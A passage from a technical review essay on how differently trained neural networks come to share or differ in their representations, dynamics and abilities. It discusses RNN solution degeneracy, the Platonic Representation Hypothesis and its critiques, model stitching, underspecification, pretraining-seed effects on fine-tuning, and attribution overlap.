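In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, using 50 seeds for each condition. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, and its activations at each step depend on the current input and its previous activations. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for differences among networks that solve the same task equally well.

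The networks learned four tasks. In the flip-flop task, a network stores the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each of several channels. In delayed discrimination, it compares two pulses separated by a delay. The other two tasks are to generate a sine wave of a given frequency and to track a position from speed and direction. Training stopped shortly after each network reached a fixed error for its task, so the networks in a group ended with similar losses.

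To measure variation in behaviour, the researchers doubled the length of the sequences (or, in delayed discrimination, the gap) and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For weights, they reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the distance between the two tables of recurrent weights. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next activations from its recent ones. If A₁ and A₂ are the tables of numbers that define two networks' rules, the distance between them is

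d = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖_F

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C.

Adding channels is one way to make a task harder. Going from one channel to three, for example, raises the number of possible states a flip-flop network has to store from two to eight. On all four tasks, harder versions made the networks' dynamics more alike and their errors on longer sequences less varied, but made their weights less alike. In delayed discrimination, a longer gap between the pulses had the same effects, as did requiring the network to report the size of the difference between them as well as its sign.

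The results for dynamics and behaviour fit the contravariance principle, which holds that a harder goal leaves fewer possible solutions, but the results for weights need another explanation. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their random starting values, which allows separate runs to end up further apart. In a shorter account of the study under the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that a solution to a harder task may also occupy a thinner slice of a higher-dimensional space, so separate solutions tend to lie further apart.

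The researchers then kept the task fixed and varied how much training changed a network's features. A network can solve some tasks "lazily" by relying on the random features it started with, while stronger feature learning reshapes those features. Like harder tasks, stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike, but it made their errors on longer sequences more varied. The average error on those sequences also rose in three of the tasks, so the networks may have overfitted to their training sequences.

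| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in errors on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Stronger feature learning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Wider network | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Sparse or low-rank weights | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Wider networks normally tend to be lazier, which can make their dynamics more varied. To control for this, the researchers scaled the weights and learning rate so that the strength of feature learning stayed roughly constant as width grew from 64 to 256 neurons. To test regularisation, they added a penalty that either pushed individual weights to zero or reduced the number of independent patterns in the weight matrix. They suggest that both penalties remove features the task doesn't need, much as choosing the smallest weights removes unnecessary information from the hidden layer in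 the theory for feedforward networks.

None of these trends carried over reliably to representations when Huang and colleagues compared activations with SVCCA. Their explanation is that recurrent networks compute through changes in activations over time, while SVCCA treats each moment as a separate input. This is plausible, but the results give no general rule for how difficulty, width or regularisation affects representational multiplicity, even in the networks they tested.

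The measures themselves could also account for part of the trends in dynamics and weights. As a baseline for dynamics, the researchers split each network's activity in two and measured the distance between the halves. This distance averaged about a tenth of the distance between different networks, so the differences between networks are real. But the baseline tended to be lower for harder tasks. In the flip-flop task, its 95% interval fell from 0.011–0.013 at the easiest level to 0.006–0.009 at the hardest. The researchers kept the settings of the dynamics measure fixed within each task, but its scale may still have shrunk as tasks got harder.

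The comparison of weights across widths has a clearer problem, because the researchers divided the distance by the number of weights. A table for 256 neurons has 16 times as many weights as one for 64, but with the random starting weights they used, the distance between two unrelated tables is only about eight times as large. The normalised distance would therefore be half as large for the wider network even before training, so the lower figures for wide networks don't by themselves show that training produced more similar weights.

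Networks trained from different seeds can be similar even when other solutions exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks one after another and penalising each new network if a linear map can predict its activity from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the same kinds of task, but stored information in patterns of activity that changed over time rather than in the stable states that recurrent networks usually rely on. Some did better under difficult conditions unlike those in training. A harder task could therefore narrow the range of solutions that training tends to produce without ruling out the others.

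### Several tasks about the same world

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) measured how the number of tasks affects representations. Transformers learned to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, given only an identification number for each city and not its coordinates. The seven kinds of question included the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, and whether two lines between cities cross.

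Networks trained on a single kind of question organised the cities very differently depending on which kind it was. In plots of the main directions of variation, the cities formed threads in networks trained on distances, a curved surface in those trained on angles, and scattered clusters in those trained on compass directions. CKA also varied substantially between seeds when the kind of question was the same.

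Park then trained networks on two or three kinds of question and compared only networks that had no kind in common. In layers 4 to 6, average CKA rose to about 0.85 with two kinds and stayed there with three. In layer 3, it continued to rise with three. Training on more kinds of question also reduced the variation between seeds, which is the result most relevant to representational multiplicity.

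This supports the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. Poor performance doesn't explain the earlier differences, because the networks trained on one kind of question answered it accurately. The exception was the question about crossing lines, which networks could learn only alongside another kind, and Park left it out of the averages. Tasks with less in common might not have the same effect, because the answers to all seven tasks depend on the same coordinates, which made them unusually well suited to producing a shared representation. Park also used only three seeds and one type of network.

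The representations formed in roughly the first 15% of training and barely changed afterward, although accuracy kept improving. If other networks behave similarly, what a network learns first could have a lasting effect on its representation.

### Learning the same tasks in opposite orders

Mutlu tested this with the pairs of digit classifiers that learned 0–4 and 5–9 in opposite orders. Each network spent ten passes through the data on each group of digits, then trained on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits as its partner. Mutlu's measure of their difference is

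1 − (CKA of the second filter layer + CKA of the 128-neuron layer) / 2

so 0 means a perfect match. The table also gives the highest disagreement that the networks' accuracies allow, which is the sum of their error rates.

| Experiment | Pairs | Difference in representations | Disagreement | Highest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First close match in accuracy | 16 | 0.139 | 3.06% | – |
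| After 10,000 common updates | 20 | 0.153 | 2.74% | 2.91% |
| After 50,000 common updates | 5 | 0.190 | 2.93% | 3.20% |
| Upright and rotated digits, 10,000 common updates | 5 | 0.165 | 2.44% | 2.57% |

The first row covers the 16 pairs that met Mutlu's standard for similar accuracy. Their differences ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. In a separate run with five pairs, the difference rose with more training on the common data, from 0.153 after 10,000 updates to 0.190 after 50,000. That rise could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the networks showed no sign of converging.

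In the last experiment, both phases contained all ten digits, upright in one phase and rotated 90 degrees in the other. The difference was about as large, so it doesn't depend on the phases having separate sets of digits.

Disagreement was also close to its maximum. After 10,000 updates, the average accuracies were 98.603% and 98.483%, so the networks could disagree on at most 1.397% + 1.517% = 2.91% of the images, and they disagreed on 2.74%. An image that both networks get wrong adds two errors to the total but at most one disagreement, so an average pair can share errors on at most 2.91% − 2.74% = 0.17% of the images. In a test set of 10,000 images, that would be 17 of the roughly 140 to 150 errors each network makes.

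That is surprisingly few, because an illegible digit would probably mislead both networks. The calculation assumes that Mutlu measured accuracy and disagreement on the same images. The ceiling could be different if the disagreement was measured on the 2,000 images used to compare representations.

To test whether one learning order left less information about the digits, Mutlu trained linear probes on the frozen activations of the 128-neuron layer. With 25 labelled images per digit, probes were 1.0 percentage point more accurate on the networks that had learned 0–4 first. This advantage fell to 0.6 points with 50 images, 0.3 with 100 and 0.1 with 500. Only the difference with 50 images was statistically significant at the 5% level. With 500, the results fell within the half-point margin that Mutlu had set in advance for equivalence.

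The networks trained with the two orders therefore contained nearly the same linearly readable information about which digit an image shows, though extracting it may take slightly more examples for one network than for the other. The probes tested only for the digit's identity, not for properties such as slant or stroke thickness, so the networks could still have different features.

One possible reason the difference lasts is that a ReLU neuron gets no update from an example that gives it a negative input, which could make old features slow to change. Mutlu found a smaller difference with LeakyReLU, which fits this explanation, but the gap between LeakyReLU and ReLU was not statistically significant. The two were almost identical after 10,000 common updates, at 0.131 for LeakyReLU and 0.130 for ReLU, and separated only later.

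The main weakness of these experiments is that they lack a control for ordinary variation between runs. Mutlu reports no pairs of networks with the same starting weights and task order but a different image order. If such pairs also differed by about 0.14, the result would reflect ordinary variation rather than an effect of task order.

The existing networks could provide a partial check. The 20 that learned 0–4 first form 190 pairs with different seeds. If their average difference were also about 0.15, reversing the task order would have about as much effect as changing the seed.

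### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world.

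"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks. Park's city experiment supports the argument about tasks.

They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell inputs that occur close together from inputs paired at random. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its representation f satisfies

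f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

If pictures of beaches and boats occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm of that ratio is about 1.4. If each picture matches exactly one caption and each caption exactly one picture, the captions have the same probabilities as the pictures, so a language model trained this way would learn the same dot products, up to a constant. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit convergence.

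"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models, grouped by how many of a set of visual tasks each could do well. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found that larger image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were more alike than smaller ones.

Huh and colleagues also measured how far vision models and language models agreed on the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models generally shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. They leave open whether such a score reflects strong alignment with some noise or major differences that still need explaining.

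### How much of the convergence is real

With so few images, wider layers alone can raise CKA. If all the activations were random, with equal variance in every direction, a vision model's layer of 1,024 neurons would score about 0.50 against a language model's layer of the same width and 0.67 against one with 8,192 neurons. The effect is usually smaller in real networks, because much of the variance lies in relatively few directions, but it still raises CKA, as the claimed convergence would.

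Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction weakened the link with language-model capability for Procrustes similarity as well as for CKA, from a correlation of 0.89 to 0.39, but not for agreement on nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that these neighbours are not very local. The ten nearest items make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024, and in a collection that small even the closest picture may not be very similar to the query. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours in a much larger collection. Agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15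 million, and agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) responds that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale. It correctly points out that the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to each query in a larger collection, so the same score tests finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement on the nearest 1% stayed stable. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so scale alone can't explain why agreement between vision and language models almost disappeared. The results are consistent with vision and language models sharing broad categories but making finer distinctions that are mostly specific to images or text.

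Whether more capable models are more alike also depends on how fine the comparison is. In a collection of a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with a vision model on an item's ten nearest neighbours, but they still agreed more on its nearest 1%.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, not between local and global structure. As a global measure, they link all 1,024 items into a tree with the smallest possible total length for each model, then count the links that two models' trees share. After correction for chance, this score generally rose with model size, much as agreement on nearest neighbours did. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

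Part of this correlation is built in, because such a tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour when no distances are tied. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the result is weaker evidence of global convergence than it first seems.

Their test of distances is more informative. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ controls how much mismatch the measure tolerates. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01.

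| Tolerance τ | Share of the neighbour score that remained | Share of the tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance must lower the scores, so the drop alone is not evidence against convergence. More importantly, the scores also rose less with model size. This fits Gröger and colleagues' finding that more capable models agree increasingly on which items are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

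### Newer models and better captions

Even the coarse trend may not continue in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones that outperform the strongest in the 2024 study on at least one benchmark. When they extended the original trend using four tests of knowledge and reasoning, it predicted the newer models' alignment with vision less accurately than their average alignment would have. The trend partly continued for two measures of everyday language prediction.

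In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found a clearer trend with better captions. They compared 21 language models with a vision model and correlated the neighbour agreement with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 with detailed human-written captions, 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. Shortening the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the difference.

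With 21 models, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.32 to 0.85 for the detailed captions and 0.04 to 0.74 for Wikipedia. Alignment was strongly correlated with performance on science questions but not significantly with performance on mathematical problem solving. Herbst and colleagues again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results support convergence at a coarse level but don't answer the objection about fine distinctions.

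Better captions do not seem to remove the difference between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues compared models on ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words, and the gains in similarity levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The size of the remaining difference depended on the measure. At that caption length, linear CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its value between vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%.

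Two models trained on the same kind of data are usually much more alike than two trained on different kinds. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ranked the similarities between captions from the same ImageNet class, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour agreement of about 0.5 between models of the same type, compared with just over 0.3 between vision and language models on their best captions.

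These comparisons are closer to representational multiplicity, but the models still differ in design, training data and performance. Larger models could have higher similarity scores because of their size, their accuracy or greater overlap in their training data. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to retrain networks of several widths on the same data, select those with equal accuracy, and use a similarity measure corrected for width.

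## Whether different features lead to different abilities

Two networks can have the same abilities even when a low similarity score shows that their activations differ. Suppose a layer has 128 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and we add 1,000 neurons that output independent random noise with the same variance. Later layers can ignore the noise, so the enlarged layer is just as useful as the original. Yet linear CKA between the two layers is √(128/1,128), or about 0.34. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) use a similar example in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* to argue for testing whether one network can use another's representation.

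High similarity scores can also hide differences in ability. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. CKA showed a larger difference than a change of random seed produces only after 97% of the components were removed. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%).

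### Joining half of one network to half of another

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, joins the early layers of one network (the sender) to the later layers of another (the receiver). Between them goes a small trainable map s:

stitched network(x) = receiver's later layers(s(sender's early layers(x)))

Both halves stay fixed, and only s is trained. It is usually a linear map plus a constant, so that it can translate between the two representations without learning much of the task itself. The result is a stitching penalty:

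penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the receiver

If the receiver gets 5% of images wrong and the stitched network gets 7% wrong, the penalty is 2 percentage points. The penalty has a direct practical meaning, unlike a CKA score.

Bansal and colleagues stitched together pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers that had different starting weights. The penalty was at most about 3 points at any layer, although CKA between such networks varied widely and could be as low as 0. The penalty was large when the sender was untrained, especially at later layers, so the map could not solve the task alone. On ImageNet, networks that had learned their features without labels could also be stitched to an ordinary classifier, with penalties of up to 5 points.

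Stitching can also show which of two representations is more useful. For example, a sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it could show only that the two differ. Bansal and colleagues concluded that separate training runs typically produce essentially the same internal representations.

### Networks that fit together but use different information

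The apple classifiers show a problem with that conclusion. If we feed network 2's roundness neuron into network 1's output step, which normally receives redness, the output step still classifies the whole apple, the cut apple and the banana correctly. The penalty is therefore zero, even though network 1 measures colour and network 2 measures shape.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found the same thing in trained networks. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits and trained one network to recognise the digit while ignoring the colour, and another to recognise the colour while ignoring the digit. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

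Colour networks might still carry some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues also tried senders that could not contain what the receiver normally uses:

| Sender's input | Receiver's original task | Best stitched accuracy | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patches of colour | Grey digits | 100% | 99% |
| Random noise in clusters, one per class (no sender network) | ImageNet photographs | 100% | 76% |
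| Photographs from ten ImageNet classes | Recordings of ten bird species | 88% | 78% |

They attribute this to the sender's activations already forming a separate cluster for each class, so the map only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to the right label. When they made the noise clusters overlap more, accuracy fell. They could also stitch a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled each digit as the next one, for example every 7 as an 8.

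For the experiments in the table, Smith and colleagues departed from normal practice by training and testing the map on a task that the receiver had never learned. The first colour experiment followed normal practice, so the objection also applies to ordinary stitching. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because training may have missed a suitable map.

There were earlier signs that stitching could be an unreliable measure of similarity. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer could fit well into a much earlier position in another network. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched layers within a single network, where each layer should match itself best. When they trained the map for accuracy, this happened only 64% of the time in ResNet18 image classifiers and 24% of the time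 in small vision Transformers. They attribute the failures to maps that produce activations unlike those the receiver normally gets, but that still lead to correct answers. When they trained the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead, each layer matched itself best every time.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) proposes a test of whether two networks ignore the same differences between images. For each training image, the method adjusts random noise until the sender's activations nearly match those for the image. It then trains the map on these artificial images, with the receiver's own responses to them as the target. If the receiver ignores the same differences as the sender, its responses to the artificial images will match its responses to the real ones, and the map will also work on real images.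 Otherwise, the responses will differ and the map will learn the wrong targets.

With ordinary stitching, the later layers of a network that relied on coloured pixels planted in its training images seemed compatible with those of a normal classifier. In the new test, the network's agreement with that classifier quickly fell to chance. Two normal classifiers with different seeds also agreed less than a network stitched to itself, so the test detects some differences between seeds that ordinary stitching misses. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for deciding which test is right.

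A low stitching penalty shows that the receiver can use the sender's activations for a particular task, but not that the networks have the same features. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. When one representation could be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other, stitching nearly always worked, but it often worked for very different representations too. Stitching also frequently worked in only one direction, so a proper test needs to try both.

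Compatibility also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega compared the layers of networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then compared them again on 20 broader groups of those classes. Compatibility was almost always at least as high for the broad groups as for the original classes. Two networks can therefore be interchangeable for one task but not for a more detailed one, and a good result on the training task doesn't guarantee that they are equally well prepared for a new task.

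### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) popularised the term "underspecification" for this problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under other conditions.

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All started from the same pretrained network but used different random seeds for this fine-tuning (further training on a new task). The models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%.

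*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* used these models to test whether such differences are visible in representations. The more a model's activations on ordinary sentences differed from those of the best model, the more its accuracy on the difficult pairs tended to differ, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57. The correlations were much weaker, 0.03 to 0.24, on two other difficult tests, which used models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. They were about 0.05 for image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs. Similarity scores therefore detect some differences in ability, but not reliably.

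Researchers need several versions of the same language model, trained with different seeds, to study the effects of pretraining seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provided 25 versions of BERT. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that predict the next token, releasing enough new runs to bring the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training.

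The models were less consistent on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 between seeds. If the four possible answers were equally common, two models would choose the same one about 63% of the time. Average scores can be stable in larger models too. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests.

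These scores measure what a model can do right after pretraining. Two models with equal scores could still differ in what they can learn next.

### 278 seeds and one new task

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with 278 small Transformers, building on Park's earlier experiment with cities. Each network had six layers and learned seven kinds of geometric fact about 5,175 cities. As before, the networks were not given the cities' coordinates, so each had to learn its own map from those facts. The networks differed only in their starting weights and data order.

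Every network then learned a new task, finding the angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups, so a network needed to represent both on a common map. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

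Pretraining losses were within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing scores about 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as evidence of generalisation, because networks that had never seen the two groups together could score up to 0.20. By this standard, 216 of the 278 networks failed. Only 15 reached 0.30, and three reached 0.40. These are peak scores during fine-tuning, so they somewhat overstate the networks' accuracy.

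Most of the networks that failed on mixed questions had still learned the training task. Median accuracy on new questions within a single group was 0.89, and the networks that failed on mixed questions did about as well on these single-group questions as the networks that succeeded.

Small differences in pretraining loss don't explain the results. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached almost exactly the same loss, and accuracy on mixed questions still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

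The pretraining seed affected scores more than chance during fine-tuning did. When the researchers fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in scores. One of the three best networks scored between 0.34 and 0.45 in 14 repeats, while two poor ones never exceeded 0.10.

Yang and Park found no sign of generally good starting weights or data orders. They took the starting weights and data order from each of ten runs and trained networks with every combination. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights worked with other data orders, or how well its data order worked with other starting weights.

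### Changing the representation

These results don't show that the representation causes the differences, so Yang and Park changed it directly. First, they gave networks each city's true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. A learned linear function turned the coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, which they added to the activations at the city's last digit in every layer after the first.

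Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. The extra numbers might have helped just by giving each city a consistent label, so the researchers also tried coordinates that they had shuffled among the cities. Accuracy stayed at 0.17. Correct geometry is therefore enough for good generalisation, at least when a network has it from the start. (This experiment used a different training setup, so its scores are not comparable with those of the 278 networks.)

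The second intervention copied the representation of a high-scoring network, the teacher, into a poor one. The recipient continued pretraining on ordinary text with an extra penalty:

penalty = ‖h₅(x) − h₅ᵗᵉᵃᶜʰᵉʳ(x)‖²

where h₅(x) is the list of layer-5 activations for text x. The penalty stayed on during fine-tuning. For comparison, Yang and Park also trained recipients to match the teacher's output probabilities on the same text.

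| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Copying outputs | Copying the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor network 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Poor network 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Network that never saw the two groups together | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Training the two poor networks to copy the teacher's outputs reduced the KL divergence between their outputs and the teacher's from 0.06 and 0.10 to 0.03 and 0.02, but did not improve their accuracy on mixed questions. Giving the output penalty five times as much weight raised accuracy only to 0.11 and 0.10. Two networks can therefore have similar outputs on the pretraining text but differ in what they can learn next.

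Other kinds of output matching might still work. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, matching logits preserved more features than matching probabilities, but Yang and Park did not test logit matching.

Ordinary training could not repair the kind of network in the last row of the table. After pretraining, the researchers gave such networks the missing facts relating the two groups, but none of 25 runs passed the 0.205 threshold.

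The improvement depended on keeping the teacher throughout fine-tuning. When Yang and Park removed it after the first stage, one poor network briefly reached 0.20 before falling to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. They attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning reshaping the copied representation.

Another experiment copied 274 different teacher networks into the same poor recipient. Every teacher helped at least a little, so part of the benefit may come from having any teacher at all, but better teachers helped more. The recipient's score had a correlation of 0.70 with how well the teacher itself generalised after fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to its layer-5 activations. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the benefit. A network with a good representation can apparently lose its advantage during ordinary fine-tuning.

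### The same test in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with the ten public seeds of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The models learned facts about 400 invented people, including which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, the training text also included questions about which country they lived in. Yang and Park then tested the models on that question for the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts.

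After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. The researchers then copied deep-layer representations from strong seeds into weak ones. As a control, they kept weak models' activations close to their original values, since limiting change alone might help.

| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | Held close to its own activations | Copying a strong seed |
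|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 of 12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-410M, first model, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.47–0.56 |
| Pythia-410M, second model, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.37 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

The ranges cover different layers, penalty strengths and, for copying, different teachers. Copying outputs again had little effect, even though the models ended up matching the teacher's predictions on 92–96% of next tokens.

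The result depends on the layer and the strength of the penalty. Copying from layer 2 of the smaller model or layer 16 of the larger one did little better than the control. Yang and Park tried the settings in the table after an early trial on Pythia-410M, with shallower layers and stronger penalties, never beat the control. The improvement at those settings is consistent, but a test with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

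The Pythia experiments also lack a weak teacher, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the quality of the strong seeds' representations and how much would come from copying any other seed. The ten Pythia-410M runs include the two with loss spikes, and Yang and Park identify their recipients only by score, so one or both could be these unusual runs. If so, the result would be weaker evidence about differences among equally good models.

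### Finding the good networks before fine-tuning

The interventions show that the representation matters, but not which of its properties matters. If researchers knew, they could pretrain several networks and keep the most promising one.

Pretraining loss does not reliably identify the networks that do well on mixed questions. Its correlation with accuracy on those questions was −0.41 across the 278 networks, but only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that reached an accuracy of 0.30. Picking 27 at random would typically find one or two. Summaries of each network's map, including how accurately a linear function could recover the cities' coordinates and how many dimensions the activations used, did no better. None had a correlation with accuracy stronger than 0.16 in either direction.

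The best measure before fine-tuning was a linear probe for the answer to the new task. Yang and Park gave each pretrained network questions about cities within a single group and trained the probe to read the correct angle from its activations just before it would answer. The 27 networks with the highest probe scores included seven of the 15 good ones, which is much better than chance but still fewer than half. Fifteen good networks are too few to establish that the probe is better than pretraining loss at finding them.

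A more reliable test is to fine-tune each network while limiting changes to its layer-5 activations. Networks with poor representations then have difficulty learning even the training questions. If we pick one network that generalises and one that doesn't, the one that generalises scores higher on questions within a single group about 95% of the time. The test doesn't need mixed questions, but it requires fine-tuning every candidate.

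## Whether an explanation of one network holds for another

Researchers who explain a network by its internals usually hope the explanation will hold for other networks that do the same task. That could mean that the networks use the same input evidence, encode the same features, or run the same algorithm. Suppose two networks detect whether a picture has exactly one of two properties, A and B. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks that either is true. Both networks use the same evidence, but they encode different features and combine them differently.

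Comparisons of neurons and sparse-autoencoder (SAE) units test the claim about features. Few neurons recur across separately trained copies of GPT-2. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that retraining an SAE on the same network changes many of its units, especially when the dictionary is large. The claims about evidence and algorithms need different tests.

### The same input evidence

Apicella and colleagues compared attribution maps from equally good networks that made the same prediction by calculating the share of top-scoring input values that two networks had in common, using the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25%. They used four methods to score each value's contribution. Plain gradients measure how a tiny change in each value affects the output. Integrated gradients add up such effects along a path from a baseline input. Occlusion hides parts of the input, and layer-wise relevance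 propagation passes the output score back through the layers.

All four methods gave the same overall pattern. Different starting weights reduced the overlap on tabular data but made less difference on images. The overlap on images hardly changed as the researchers relaxed the accuracy tolerance. They suggest that accidental agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 photograph contains about 307 values instead of a handful. But two random lists would share about 10% of their entries on average however long the lists were, so the number of values can't explain a higher average overlap.

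*Rashomon in the Streets* ranked the features that driving models used to explain a car's actions. The rankings differed significantly among equally good boosted-tree models and among equally good graph networks. The paper suggests that this disagreement comes from the problem itself, though two kinds of model are limited evidence for that.

Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap between two networks' top pixels does not establish that the networks have different mechanisms. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so one network could detect the edge of a shoe from one column of pixels and another network from the next column. Their lists of top pixels might then have nothing in common, although both networks detect the same edge. Different attribution methods can also give different results for the same network and input.

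Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion depend only on how the output changes with the input, so two networks that compute the same function get identical scores, however different their hidden layers are. Different scores show that the functions differ, but perhaps only on inputs that never occur. Suppose redness and roundness are equal in every training picture. A network that outputs redness and one that outputs 11 × redness − 10 × roundness agree on all of these pictures, yet their gradients are (1, 0) and (11, −10).

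### Identical behaviour in a taxi

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a simulated taxi has to pick up passengers and drop them off without running out of fuel. The researchers computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 networks from different seeds to imitate it. For each network, they used a program called a model checker to construct all the states the taxi could reach and the transitions between them. This check covers every possible course of events, and it showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

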